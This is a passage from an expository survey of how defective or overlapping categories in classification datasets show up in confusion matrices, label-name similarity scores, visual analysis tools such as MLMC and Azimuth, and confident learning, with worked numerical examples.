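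A separate WordNet entry, which is not among the 1,000 categories, gives "tiger cat" a third meaning, a wild cat of Central and South America. Volkov and colleagues found oncillas, a species of that kind, among the pictures of tabbies and tigers. The table cannot show this because ImageNet has no category for oncillas, so OpenCLIP had to assign them to other categories.

The results for portable computers look more like those for a pair of synonyms.

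| Label | laptop | notebook | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
| notebook | 17.2 | 65.8 | 17.0 |

OpenCLIP classified about four-fifths of the pictures with each label as either laptop or notebook. Among those, its choice matched the label for 45% of the laptops and 79% of the notebooks, an average of about 62%. Kisel and colleagues describe this as not far from random guessing. The remaining fifth may include many pictures that show other things besides a computer.

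The exchange is less even than in the invented example because OpenCLIP was biased towards "notebook". That bias depends heavily on the category names. OpenCLIP recognised 16% of the notebooks with ImageNet's original names, but 66% with OpenAI's revised names, which call the category "notebook computer". If the two kinds of computer really looked different, recognition should not depend so much on their names.

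WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer that fits on the user's lap, and a notebook as a small, compact one. The terms once suggested different sizes, but people now use them interchangeably. Volkov and colleagues accept either label for both kinds of computer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) likewise treats 14 pairs of ImageNet categories as duplicates.

### Broad and residual categories in practice

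In the invented example, the classifier assigned papers with the broad label "physics" to narrower topics. Real classifiers often make the opposite error and assign items from a narrow category to a broader one. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (Prasse, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures from posts about climate change, using categories that social scientists had designed. The models labelled some pictures of polar bears "land mammals", but did not label other land mammals "polar bears".

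Prasse and colleagues suggest two explanations: the model may overpredict general categories, or it may overpredict those that were frequent in its training data. So a one-way confusion may show that one category contains another, but one has to read the definitions to tell which is broader, because the direction of the confusion does not reliably show it.

Their results for the consequences of climate change show how a residual category behaves. The figures are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model they tested.

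| Label | Prediction | Share of the label's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| human rights | other consequences | 30% |
| sea level rise | floods | 24% |
| no consequences | other consequences | 13% |
| other consequences | other extreme weather events | 11% |
| other consequences | rising temperature | 8% |
| other consequences | biodiversity loss | 8% |

Pictures from specific categories were misclassified as "Other consequences", and vice versa. This fits a category defined only by what the others leave out. A photograph of a flooded street seldom shows where the water came from, so "Sea level rise" may be too specific a category for pictures.

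The labels in this large collection probably contributed to the confusions, since they were assigned automatically and then checked by non-experts. Prasse and colleagues found fewer and milder confusions in a smaller collection of 1,038 pictures labelled by experts.

A broad category can also show up as a column of the confusion matrix that contains errors from many rows. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) used a classifier to sort inconsistencies in companies' disclosures by type. The classifier assigned 20.1% of the "pragmatic" cases to "logical", along with 15.6% of the "referential" and 14.1% of the "specificity and scope" cases. "Factual" and "temporal" were confused in both directions, at 20.4% and 13.8%. These errors suggest that "logical" is too general and that "factual" and "temporal" overlap, but "logical" might also just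 be the classifier's default answer. The paper concludes that people would have to review the cases to tell whether the categories are ambiguous or the classifier is making mistakes.

The evidence of a defective category is a little better for "development", a label for parts of research papers in *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026). Both a set of hand-written rules and large language models confused it with several other kinds of section, and these methods work so differently that they are unlikely to share a technical weakness. By contrast, the rules themselves were at fault when they put 23 literature reviews under "introduction", because they defined introductions too broadly.

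### Finding the patterns among a thousand categories

A confusion matrix for all of ImageNet has a million cells, too many to read one by one. Kisel and colleagues narrowed the search by starting with categories on which EfficientNet-L2, a strong image classifier, had high error rates. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins similar items into small groups and small groups into larger ones.

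Kisel and colleagues reviewed the groups the program proposed by hand and decided how the categories in each were related, for example as part and whole or as near-synonyms. This produced 48 problem groups covering 151 categories. Each group has two to ten categories, and some contain several kinds of relationship.

On the more than one million training pictures, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 75.4% for these categories and 88.0% for the others. The gap was nearly the same on the validation pictures, so having only 50 of them per category does not explain it.

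Another approach is to put related categories next to each other in the matrix. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* describes a program that does this by ordering ImageNet's categories by their position in the WordNet tree. Most errors then form blocks along the diagonal, as when a classifier confuses two breeds of dog. Frequent errors far from the diagonal are more surprising, and some of them revealed duplicates that WordNet had put in different branches, such as "bassinet" and "cradle". Others involved categories with no single appearance, such as "groom", which a classifier often confused with "suit", probably because grooms often wear suits.

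According to the paper, these problems had gone largely unnoticed because researchers compared classifiers by top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the classifier's five best guesses. A classifier that cannot distinguish "bassinet" from "cradle" will usually include both in its five guesses, so the confusion does not count as an error.

### When examples have several labels

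A confusion matrix records each error as one label replacing another, which makes little sense for multi-label data. If a recording is labelled "child" and "female" and a classifier predicts "male" and "percussive", it has missed two labels and added two wrong ones, but nothing determines which wrong label replaced which right one.

Treating each combination of labels as a category makes a confusion matrix possible again, but *Open Evaluation Tool for Layout Analysis of Document Images* (2017) points out that the matrix then has 2²ⁿ cells for *n* labels, or 16,384 for seven. Doknic and colleagues' 80-by-80 table for their recordings was smaller only because it left out combinations that never occurred. Even so, the errors for a single label were scattered over all the combinations that contained it.

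*Neo* shows how to keep using a confusion matrix for some of these datasets. If every fruit is labelled with one of three kinds and one of three tastes, the full matrix has 81 cells, but a user can add up the results over all tastes to get a three-by-three matrix of kinds. This works when the labels answer separate questions. It is less useful for the topics of a paper, where any number may apply.

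Doknic and colleagues built their program, MLMC, to do without the matrix. They designed it with two researchers who had this problem, one classifying scientific papers by topic and the other classifying recordings of birds. Their datasets had between 108 and 1,500 labels. MLMC shows the results in three ways:

- For each example, it shows the text, picture or recording beside rows of dots that mark the dataset's labels and each classifier's predictions. A bar gives the Jaccard index, the measure of how far the two sets of labels match.
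- For each label, it shows every classifier's F1 score as a bar, and a scatterplot of precision against recall. Users can sort the labels by score, and selecting one hides the examples that do not involve it.
- For each classifier, it shows average scores and a table of how similar the classifier's predictions are to the dataset's labels and to every other classifier's predictions.

The label view makes some defective categories easy to spot. Doknic and colleagues compared five classifiers of scientific papers and sorted the labels by total F1 score. Ten labels scored zero, meaning that no classifier had ever predicted them correctly. In the invented example, "unclear" would appear at the same end of the list, but a sound but very rare topic would too, and the user would have to open the papers to tell them apart.

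MLMC gives a label an F1 score of 100% if it appears in neither the dataset's labels nor the classifier's predictions. This could mislead a user into thinking that an unused category has no problems.

The table of similarities helps show whether several classifiers fail independently. In a test of nine classifiers of sound recordings, two made predictions that were 90% alike, and the same person had made both classifiers. If both miss the same label, that is hardly more evidence of a defective category than if only one does.

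### What MLMC's users noticed

Doknic and colleagues ran two small studies. In the first, six people with a background in computer science, all aged 21 to 30, used the program remotely for up to an hour. They worked with a set of captioned photographs and the set of scientific papers. For each set, they had to describe how the classifiers differed, say which they preferred, and name one good label and one problematic one. The questions had no right answers because the study tested whether people could understand the program. The program scored 83 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

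For the papers, at least two of the six users picked out the artefactual label "unclear". One user said some labels might be problematic because they were too general or too specific for the document. Users also suggested accounting for overlaps between labels, for instance by comparing their meanings, and sorting or filtering by disagreement between classifiers.

These are sensible observations, but they are weak evidence that the program helps people find defective categories. The users had been asked to name a problematic label, so they were bound to name one. "Unclear" is an odd name for a research topic, and someone might well have picked it from a list of the labels without seeing a classifier's results. Doknic and colleagues did not count how many defective labels the dataset had or how many the users missed. The remarks about labels being too general or too specific came from one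 person.

Sorting by disagreement between classifiers might also have missed "unclear". If every classifier gives the same topic to a paper labelled "unclear", the classifiers agree with each other but not with the label, so a user would have to sort by disagreement with the label instead.

The second study timed six master's and doctoral students as they answered five questions, once with MLMC and once with confusion matrices in a spreadsheet. Half started with MLMC and half with the spreadsheet. The data were 816 sound recordings with seven labels. The students had to pick the best of five classifiers, find the one most similar to a given classifier, say whether a classifier made more false positives or false negatives, and identify the labels on which it made the fewest and the most errors.

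| | Confusion matrices | MLMC |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for five questions | 23 min | 2 min 49 s |
| Correct answers, out of 30 | 19 | 29 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The differences are large for such a small group, and every student was faster with MLMC. But an 80-by-80 spreadsheet is a poor tool for these questions, while MLMC displays most of the answers directly. One student got all five right with the spreadsheet.

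None of the questions was about whether a label was wrong or a category defective. To make the comparison fair, Doknic and colleagues had also removed the view that shows individual examples, which a reviewer would need to judge a label. The study shows that people can read classifiers' scores more quickly in MLMC, but nobody has yet timed them using it to look for defective categories.

### Overlapping requests to a virtual assistant

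In *Azimuth*, Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2022) looked for defective categories more deliberately. Azimuth is a program that analyses text classifiers' errors, and they tried it on CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant. Each request belongs to one of 150 intents, such as "translate" or "lost luggage", or to a further category for requests outside the assistant's scope.

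Most of their findings relied on more than classifier errors. Azimuth also measures how similar the requests are in meaning and marks those whose closest neighbours have a different label. This can reveal an overlap between categories even where the classifier predicts the given label. The two methods often identify the same requests, though, since the classifier's accuracy was roughly 25% below average on the marked ones.

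One overlap was between "restaurant suggestion" and "travel suggestion". The dataset labels requests that mention a restaurant in a particular city as "travel suggestion". The classifier had not learned this convention, and a person who had not been told of it would probably make the same mistake. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues suggest that multi-label classification might suit some of these requests better.

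They also describe "translate" and "define" as covering a very wide range of meanings, and so hard to predict. Their example is "how do I ask about the weather in chinese", which the classifier labelled "weather". This seems to be the classifier's fault. The "translate" category is broad, since people can translate sentences about anything, but hardly anyone would doubt that this request belongs in it.

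Another error came from a gap in the training data. The classifier put a request about "travel time" under "travel alert" instead of "distance". The most similar training requests were mostly labelled "distance", but they did not contain the word "travel", which was much more common under "travel alert". Adding training requests about travel times might fix this without changing the categories.

The same search turned up 25 wrong labels in the training set and 18 in the evaluation set. Four requests had the label "change accent" instead of "change account", probably because the names look alike.

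Sorting examples by how strongly a classifier disagrees with their labels can also reveal individual mistakes of this kind. *Bad Labels* (2021), a blog post, did this with Reddit comments labelled by emotion and quickly found comments that thanked someone but lacked the label "gratitude". Confident learning is based on a similar idea. To tell whether the category itself is defective, a reviewer has to check whether the suspect examples keep falling between the same two categories, as the requests about restaurants did.

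## Can similarity between labels predict which categories overlap?

A dataset with 239 categories has 28,441 possible pairs, far too many to review by hand. A measure of similarity could show which pairs to check first. MLMC's test users suggested comparing what the labels mean. A reviewer can also count the examples that have both labels, or the times a classifier mistakes one category for the other. These measures often identify different categories as close.

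### Names, shared examples and errors

To compare two names, a language model first turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a drawn as an arrow. Suppose "acoustics" has the embedding (3, 4) and "sound research" has (4, 3). Then a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If "unclear" has the embedding (4, −3), its cosine with "acoustics" is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Computing the cosine requires only the category names, so the makers of a dataset could use it before collecting any examples.

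For examples with several labels, the Jaccard index can compare two categories in the same way that it compares two sets of labels:

J(A, B) = examples with both labels / examples with at least one of them

If 60 photographs have the label "microphone", 40 have "stage" and 25 have both, then 75 have at least one, and the Jaccard index is 25/75 = 0.33. The index is always zero in a single-label dataset, because no photograph has two labels. It is also low when a large category contains a small one. If 100 pictures have the label "tusker" and only 10 have "African elephant", the index is 0.10 even if all 10 are also labelled "tusker". Near-synonyms can score low too, because an annotator who has chosen "laptop" may see no need to add "notebook".

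Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, measure similarity by a classifier's errors:

ClassSim(i, j) = ½ × (share of i's examples classified as j + share of j's examples classified as i)

In the invented example of research papers, the classifier put 45 of 100 "acoustics" papers under "sound research" and 46 of 100 "sound research" papers under "acoustics", so the ClassSim of the two categories is ½ × (0.45 + 0.46) = 0.455. For "physics" and "optics" it is ½ × (0.35 + 0.10) = 0.225.

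The formula uses a classifier's mistakes to measure overlap because even a perfect classifier has to make mistakes where two categories contain the same kinds of pictures. But real classifiers also make avoidable mistakes, which raise the score without any change in the categories.

The score also depends heavily on the type of classifier. Arino and Kikuta collected pictures in 16 categories from Bing's image search and trained two types of classifier on them. The first was a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category, so two of them could accept the same picture. The second was a single classifier that had to choose one category.

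| Pair | Separate yes-or-no classifiers | One classifier for all categories |
|---|---|---|
| sunset, sunrise | 0.902 | 0.353 |
| sky, clouds | 0.787 | 0.248 |
| city, buildings | 0.656 | 0.122 |
| bay, beach | 0.626 | 0.246 |

The second column is lower because a classifier that must choose one category will still get about half the pictures right when two categories are identical. The order also changes. "Buildings" was clearly the closest category to "city" with separate classifiers, but "bay" was just ahead of it with the single classifier, at 0.123 to 0.122. Scores from different kinds of classifier are therefore not comparable.

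Averaging the two directions also hides whether the errors mostly go one way. OpenCLIP's results for ImageNet give a ClassSim of 0.33 for "tiger cat" and "tabby cat" and 0.31 for "laptop" and "notebook". The scores are nearly equal, but most of the cat errors went from "tiger cat" to "tabby cat", while the computer errors were more evenly split between the two directions.

Arino and Kikuta suggest merging "bay" and "beach" to improve classification. That would probably raise the score, but bays and beaches are different things, and many photographs show both. Allowing two labels per photograph would be better. The case for merging "sunset" and "sunrise" is stronger, because a photograph seldom shows which it is.

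### How well names predict confusion

*DRAGON* tests whether classifiers confuse labels with similar names. Its dataset contains 825,000 software repositories, which are collections of a project's files, with 239 topics that mostly describe what the software is for. These were some of the most similar pairs of names:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| debugger, debugging | 0.91 |
| deep learning, deep neural network | 0.87 |
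| data visualization, visualization | 0.86 |
| autonomous car, autonomous driving | 0.85 |

The paper proposes such pairs as candidates for merging. For the thirty most frequent labels, it also compares the similarity of each pair with the number of times the classifier confused the two labels. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.34. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 0.39. On both measures, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

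Squaring the correlation of 0.34 shows that a straight-line relationship with name similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in confusion. For the rank orders, the share is about 15%. The paper reports a probability of less than 10⁻²⁵ that such a strong relationship would arise by chance. This is good evidence that a relationship exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the relationship is.

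Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from using counts instead of rates. The classifier predicted "game" for "video game development" 487 times, although the names have a similarity of 0.48. It predicted "artificial neural network" for "deep neural network" 213 times, and those names have a similarity of 0.72. "Game" is one of the most common topics in the dataset, so the classifier had many more opportunities to make the first mistake. The correlation between similarity and error rates might be higher.

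Rarity can also keep a classifier from confusing two similar labels. For "autonomous car", *DRAGON* lists the mistaken predictions "robotics", "simulation" and "algorithm", but not "autonomous driving". Only 14 test repositories had the label "autonomous driving". If it was as rare in the training data, the classifier would seldom have predicted it for any repository.

### Similar names, different things

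"Front end" and "back end" have a similarity of 0.76, and the classifier often confuses them. A program's front end is the part its users see, and its back end runs out of sight, usually on a server. Programmers have little trouble telling the two apart, and merging the labels would make it harder to find the right kind of project. But many projects have both parts, and the labels come from topics that the projects' owners chose. If an owner listed only one and the classifier predicts the other, the prediction is counted as an error because a label is missing, even though the categories are sound.

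Even "debugger" and "debugging" are not quite the same, because a debugger is a tool for finding faults in programs and a set of debugging exercises contains no such tool. Whether to merge them depends on what people search for. Label similarity fails most extremely for ImageNet's two "crane" categories, one for birds and one for machines, whose names have a cosine similarity of 1.

Conversely, labels with different meanings can apply to the same pictures, as with "sea anemone" and "anemone fish" or "microphone" and "stage". The first two names share a word, which may raise their similarity, but a microphone and a stage have little in common except where people use them. Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic F1 Scores*, distinguish semantic relations, between labels with similar meanings, from associative ones, between labels that tend to occur together. Name similarity is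 meant to capture semantic relations, while the Jaccard index captures associative ones, though not in ImageNet, where each picture has only one label.

Similar names can also create overlaps that would not otherwise exist. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories and used each search term as the label, without checking the results. Depending on the category, only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct. For 100 categories chosen to avoid overlaps, a classifier trained on 1.45 million of these pictures still had a lower error rate (10.56%) than one trained on ImageNet's own pictures (15%).

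They then added 35 categories, some of which overlapped with the first 100. The classifier still did better on most categories than it did with ImageNet's training pictures, but it did extremely badly on those with related search terms. It put most of the test pictures of ice lollies under "ice cream", because the two searches had returned pictures of the same things. The same type of classifier scored above 60% on every category when it learned from ImageNet's checked pictures. Ice lollies and ice cream are therefore distinct enough to classify, and the overlap came from the way the pictures were collected. When search terms serve as labels, similar names are a useful warning that categories may overlap.

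### Names that do not describe their contents

Predicting overlap from name similarity relies on each name describing what is in its category. The name "canoe" did not, and OpenCLIP recognised that category far better under the name "kayak". The validation pictures all show kayaks, but the training pictures show mainly canoes. The similarity of "canoe" to "paddle" or any other name would be the same for both sets of pictures, even though their contents differ.

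"Sorrel", the category for horses of that colour, has a correct but ambiguous name, whose embedding is probably closer to those of herb names than to those of horse names. "Maillot" is ambiguous within ImageNet itself, where it names a category for dancers' tights and also appears in the name of a category for one-piece bathing suits.

A name can also cause errors in a neighbouring category. When Kisel and colleagues changed "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot", OpenCLIP's accuracy on that category rose from 48% to 84%. Its accuracy on "espresso machine" also rose, from 50% to 72%, although that name had not changed. Espresso machines make coffee, so the model had presumably labelled some pictures of them "coffeemaker".

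They found these names by trial and error, so some of the gains may come from choosing wording that happened to suit the validation pictures. The kayak result is more convincing because they could explain it by looking at the pictures.

### Do new names repair the categories?

If similar names confuse a classifier, rewriting them might help. *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tests this on six datasets of requests to chatbots. For each new request, the program finds the 20 most similar training requests and groups them by label. A language model receives these groups and rewrites any label name it flags as unclear. For example, it changes "verify_pan" to "verify_pan_card_details" to distinguish requests about an Indian tax card from requests about bank details. The model then classifies the new request using the revised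 names.

This raised accuracy for all three models on all six datasets, by between 0.22 and 7.51 percentage points. The largest gain came from the smallest model, on requests to a mattress shop.

The revised names were usually less alike than the originals. For Llama 3 8B, average similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.74. But accuracy does not closely follow this measure. On requests to a fitness supplement shop, the revised names from Qwen2.5 7B were more alike than the originals (0.83, up from 0.80), and accuracy still rose slightly.

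With two of the models, Park and colleagues also rewrote the names once for the whole dataset, using all the training requests. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B, it fell by 4.23 points on BANKING77, a dataset of banking requests, and by 7.43 points on CLINC150. If the original names had been the main defect, one good set of replacements should have helped. The gains seem to come largely from adapting the names to each request.

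Some of the new names, such as "i_want_to_return_my_mattress", also mostly just repeated a customer's words. Such a name can help the model match a new request to an old one, but it would be a poor definition for an annotator, who needs to know what else belongs in the category.

Renaming a category doesn't change which requests belong to it. A name that mentioned restaurants would help a classifier follow CLINC150's convention for "travel suggestion", but the category would still overlap with "restaurant suggestion". A better name is useful when a sound category has a bad one, as with "sorrel". If two categories contain the same things, better names only help the classifier guess which label the dataset uses.

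### Splitting labels into parts

Long labels often overlap because they share a component. *Leveraging Label Semantics and Meta-Label Refinement for Multi-Label Question Classification* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2024) studied school exercises with labels such as "Using Pythagorean Theorem for Calculation" and "Angle Calculation in Triangles". Two graduate students in education split 721 such labels into 365 parts, called meta-labels, including "Pythagorean Theorem" and "Calculation".

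One classifier scores the original labels and another scores the parts. The program then multiplies each label's score by the average score of its parts. Suppose label A scores 0.50 and its parts 0.9 and 0.3, while label B scores 0.45 and its parts 0.9 and 0.8. A's final score is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 and B's is 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, so B overtakes A.

Dong and colleagues tested this on exercises in junior mathematics and had the language model GPT-4o-mini split the labels too. The table gives scores in percent. Top-1 precision is the share of first choices that match one of an exercise's labels, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels.

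| Method | Number of parts | Top-1 precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parts | – | 77.26 | 63.54 |
| Parts made by people | 365 | 78.36 | 64.03 |
| Parts made by GPT-4o-mini | 587 | 77.63 | 62.96 |

The gains are small, and macro-F1 fell with the automatic parts, even though both ways of splitting the labels made their names much less similar. Among pairs of original labels, 59.6% had a similarity above 0.8, compared with about 2% of pairs of parts with either method. Lower name similarity is evidently not enough to make a better set of labels. Dong and colleagues suspect that the model produced too many parts, some of which were not independent.

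Parts could fix the overlap between labels if annotators assigned them to the exercises directly, because two exercises could then share "Calculation" without needing the same long label. In this experiment, though, each exercise received the parts of its existing labels, so an exercise with a wrong label got wrong parts. The final score also still measured agreement with the original labels.

### Partial credit for near misses

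Another approach leaves the categories alone and changes the score. Ordinary F1 treats "disgust" as completely wrong when the dataset's label is "anger", just as it would "joy". Chochlakis and colleagues give partial credit, using a table of similarities between labels from 0 to 1. Their measure has three steps:

- Semantic precision: for each predicted label, take its similarity to the closest of the dataset's labels, and average the results.
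- Semantic recall: for each of the dataset's labels, take its similarity to the closest prediction, and average the results.
- Semantic F1: take the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a text has the labels "anger" and "sadness", and a classifier predicts only "disgust", which has a similarity of 0.8 to anger and 0.4 to sadness. Precision is 0.8, recall is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and semantic F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.69. Ordinary F1 is zero. If every label has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to all others, semantic F1 equals ordinary F1.

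Chochlakis and colleagues tested semantic F1 by arranging 24 artificial labels in a circle and replacing correct labels with others at various distances. Semantic F1 fell steadily as the distance grew, while ordinary F1 hardly changed. Semantic F1 still worked when they added moderate noise to the similarities between labels, but it lost its advantage when they shuffled the similarity table. This shows that the measure works if the similarities are right, but people still have to decide what those similarities should be.

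Chochlakis and colleagues took the similarities for one set of emotions from a psychologist's wheel of emotions. For another set, they used how often the labels occurred together in the training data, and warned that these figures might not hold in other settings. Applied to images, the co-occurrence method would give credit for answering "anemone fish" when the photograph shows only a sea anemone.

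*DRAGON* uses a simpler rule that gives full credit for any label whose name is similar enough to a correct one. When the classifier proposed five topics for every repository, its precision was 0.197. Precision is bound to be low in this setting because 83.6% of the repositories have only one topic. Accepting names with a similarity above 0.5 raised precision to 0.314, while a stricter threshold of 0.7 raised it only to 0.233.

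Both thresholds accept "front end" as an answer for "back end" but reject "game" for "video game development", although the broader answer is plainly true. The paper recommends keeping strict scores as the main result and lenient ones as a supplement, which seems right given these mistakes.

### The same names in different datasets

Comparing names is especially risky across datasets, because two research groups can use the same name for different things. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels of 18 datasets. One uses "hate speech" only for threats and incitement to violence, and puts insults, humiliation and discrimination under "offensive language". Three others call all of these "hate speech". A classifier that had learned the first dataset's labels perfectly would make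 errors on the other three, though neither the classifier nor the labels would necessarily be at fault.

Different names can also mean the same thing. The subject of the abuse is its "target" in some of the datasets and the "topic", "theme" or "domain" in others. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) adds that examples labelled "identity attack" would fall under hate speech.

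Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues propose a common scheme that describes the target, intensity, directness, theme and context of the abuse separately. The disagreement over "hate speech" becomes partly a question of how intense the abuse has to be. The scheme is much like splitting long labels into parts, and it has the same limitation if researchers only translate the old labels. An example labelled "hate speech" in one of the broader datasets might be a threat or an insult, and someone would have to read it to know which.

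Datasets for testing the safety of AI models have similar problems. *SalamahBench* (2026), on Arabic language models, notes that research groups often use their own safety categories, even though the industry consortium MLCommons has published a common list. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) maps existing datasets to six kinds of harm. These datasets include XTREMESPEECH, which grades posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and AfriHate, which labels them as hate, abusive or neutral. The mapping helps researchers count the harms that the datasets cover, but it does not make "dangerous" in XTREMESPEECH equivalent to "hate" in AfriHate.

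Comparing the examples is a better method than comparing the category names. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) computed embeddings for the prompts in five safety benchmarks and grouped similar prompts together. It identified six main categories of harm, which the benchmarks covered unevenly. For instance, a benchmark from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The groups were only moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.470. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when items lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

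Grouping prompts shows which topics two benchmarks share, but the benchmarks may still have different rules for which prompts on a topic are harmful. Researchers would need to label the same prompts under both sets of rules to find out. They could then calculate the Jaccard index for any two categories, whatever their names.

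## How do algorithms find suspect labels?

A confusion matrix or a similarity score can show which pairs of categories to check, but a reviewer still needs to know which examples to open. Several algorithms list suspect examples by comparing each label with the output of one or more classifiers. Confident learning, one of the most widely used, also estimates how many labels are wrong and which categories the mislabelled examples belong to.

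### Confident learning, step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the dataset's labels and a classifier's probability for every category on every example. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a classifier that was not trained on the example. A classifier trained on the example might have memorised its label, even if the label is wrong.

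Cross-validation provides such probabilities for a whole dataset. Northcutt and colleagues split the dataset into four parts, train a classifier on three of them and apply it to the fourth. They repeat this until they have applied a classifier to every part.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pages labelled "letter" and 100 labelled "memo", and cross-validation gives these probabilities:

| Label | Pages | Probability of letter | Probability of memo |
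|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| letter | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| letter | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| memo | 70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| memo | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| memo | 20 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Each category then gets its own threshold, which is the category's average probability among the examples labelled with it:

- letter: (80 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.80
- memo: (70 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.70

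A separate threshold for each category accounts for a classifier that is generally more confident about one category than another. Here, a probability of 0.75 is below average for a letter but above average for a memo.

The next step is to count the pages that reach a threshold. A page counts as a confident letter if its probability of being a letter is at least 0.80, and as a confident memo if its probability of being a memo is at least 0.70. With more categories, an example can reach several thresholds, in which case it counts towards the category with the highest probability. An example that reaches none is not counted.

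| Label | Confident letter | Confident memo | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| memo | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The suspects are the 10 "letters" that look like memos and the 20 "memos" that look like letters. An ordinary confusion matrix would show 40 errors, because it also counts the 10 "memos" with a 0.60 probability of being letters. Confident learning excludes those 10 because the classifier's predictions for them are uncertain.

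To estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole dataset, the method scales each row up to the number of pages with that label. The "letter" row becomes 88.9 and 11.1, and the "memo" row becomes 22.2 and 77.8. Dividing by all 200 pages gives the joint distribution, which is the estimated share of pages with each combination of label and true category:

| Label | Really a letter | Really a memo |
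|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| memo | 0.111 | 0.389 |

The estimated share of wrong labels is 0.056 + 0.111 = 0.167, or about 33 pages. This is slightly more than the 30 suspects because the scaling treats the unclear pages as if they were mislabelled as often as the clear ones.

Finally, the method ranks the pages so that reviewers can start with the most suspect. One ranking uses self-confidence, the probability of the page's own label. Another uses the margin, that probability minus the highest probability of any other category. The 20 suspect memos come first in both rankings, with a self-confidence of 0.15 and a margin of −0.70, followed by the 10 suspect letters, with 0.20 and −0.60. A reviewer who checked the estimated 33 pages would see these 30 and three of the unclear memos.

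### From single labels to pairs of categories

If many of the suspects fall between the same two categories, the categories themselves may be at fault. Northcutt and colleagues listed the ten largest off-diagonal counts for ImageNet's training pictures:

| Label | Confident prediction | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| projectile | missile | 645 |
| tub | bathtub | 539 |
| breastplate | cuirass | 476 |
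| green lizard | chameleon | 437 |
| chameleon | green lizard | 435 |
| missile | projectile | 433 |
| maillot | maillot | 417 |
| horned viper | sidewinder | 416 |
| corn | ear | 410 |
| keyboard | space bar | 407 |

Most of these pairs have defects that earlier sections described. A missile is a kind of projectile, a space bar is part of a keyboard, and an ear of corn is corn. But a green lizard and a chameleon are different animals, even though their counts in the two directions are almost equal. Merging those two categories would hide either a weakness of the classifier or a lot of wrong labels.

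The software package Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, has one function that suggests categories to merge and another that suggests categories to remove. For each pair of categories, it reports the estimated number of overlapping labels and the joint probability, which is that number divided by the size of the dataset. In the worked example, adding letters labelled as memos to memos labelled as letters gives 33 overlapping labels and a joint probability of 0.167. Careless annotation could produce the same figures as a real overlap between the two categories, so it is worth reading some of the pages before merging them.

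MIT's course page *Label Errors and Confident Learning* recommends keeping only one of two categories when one is a kind or part of the other. This works for a single-label dataset, but allowing an example to have both labels would keep the distinction for people who need it.

The thresholds seem to add little when looking for such pairs. An ordinary confusion matrix built from the same out-of-sample predictions gave lower counts for all ten pairs but put them in the same order. Its counts were lower because, with 1,000 categories, a threshold can be low enough that a picture labelled "projectile" counts as a confident missile even if "projectile" is still the classifier's first choice.

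### What the method assumes

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others. Each example must have one true category. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on that category, so that every missile is equally likely to be labelled "projectile". The classifier's probabilities must fall on the right side of the thresholds, but they don't have to be perfect. In one of their examples, a picture of a dog is labelled "fox". An ideal classifier would give "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.8, so a real classifier can underestimate the probability by almost 0.1 without missing the error.

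They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after switching some of the labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the default version had a precision of 77% to 78% and a recall of 84% to 91%. This was a favourable test, because they switched labels at rates that depended only on the category.

People's mistakes depend on the example too. An annotator is more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph of a polecat than a sharp one. The assumption that every example has one true category also fails when categories overlap, as with a report written as a memo. Confident learning can still flag such a page, but "memo" is no more correct a label for it than "report".

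*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that the method misses many wrong labels, particularly when wrong labels in the training data have made the classifier worse. On RVL-CDIP, the method found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels that Larson and Leach had found by review.

### Examples with several labels

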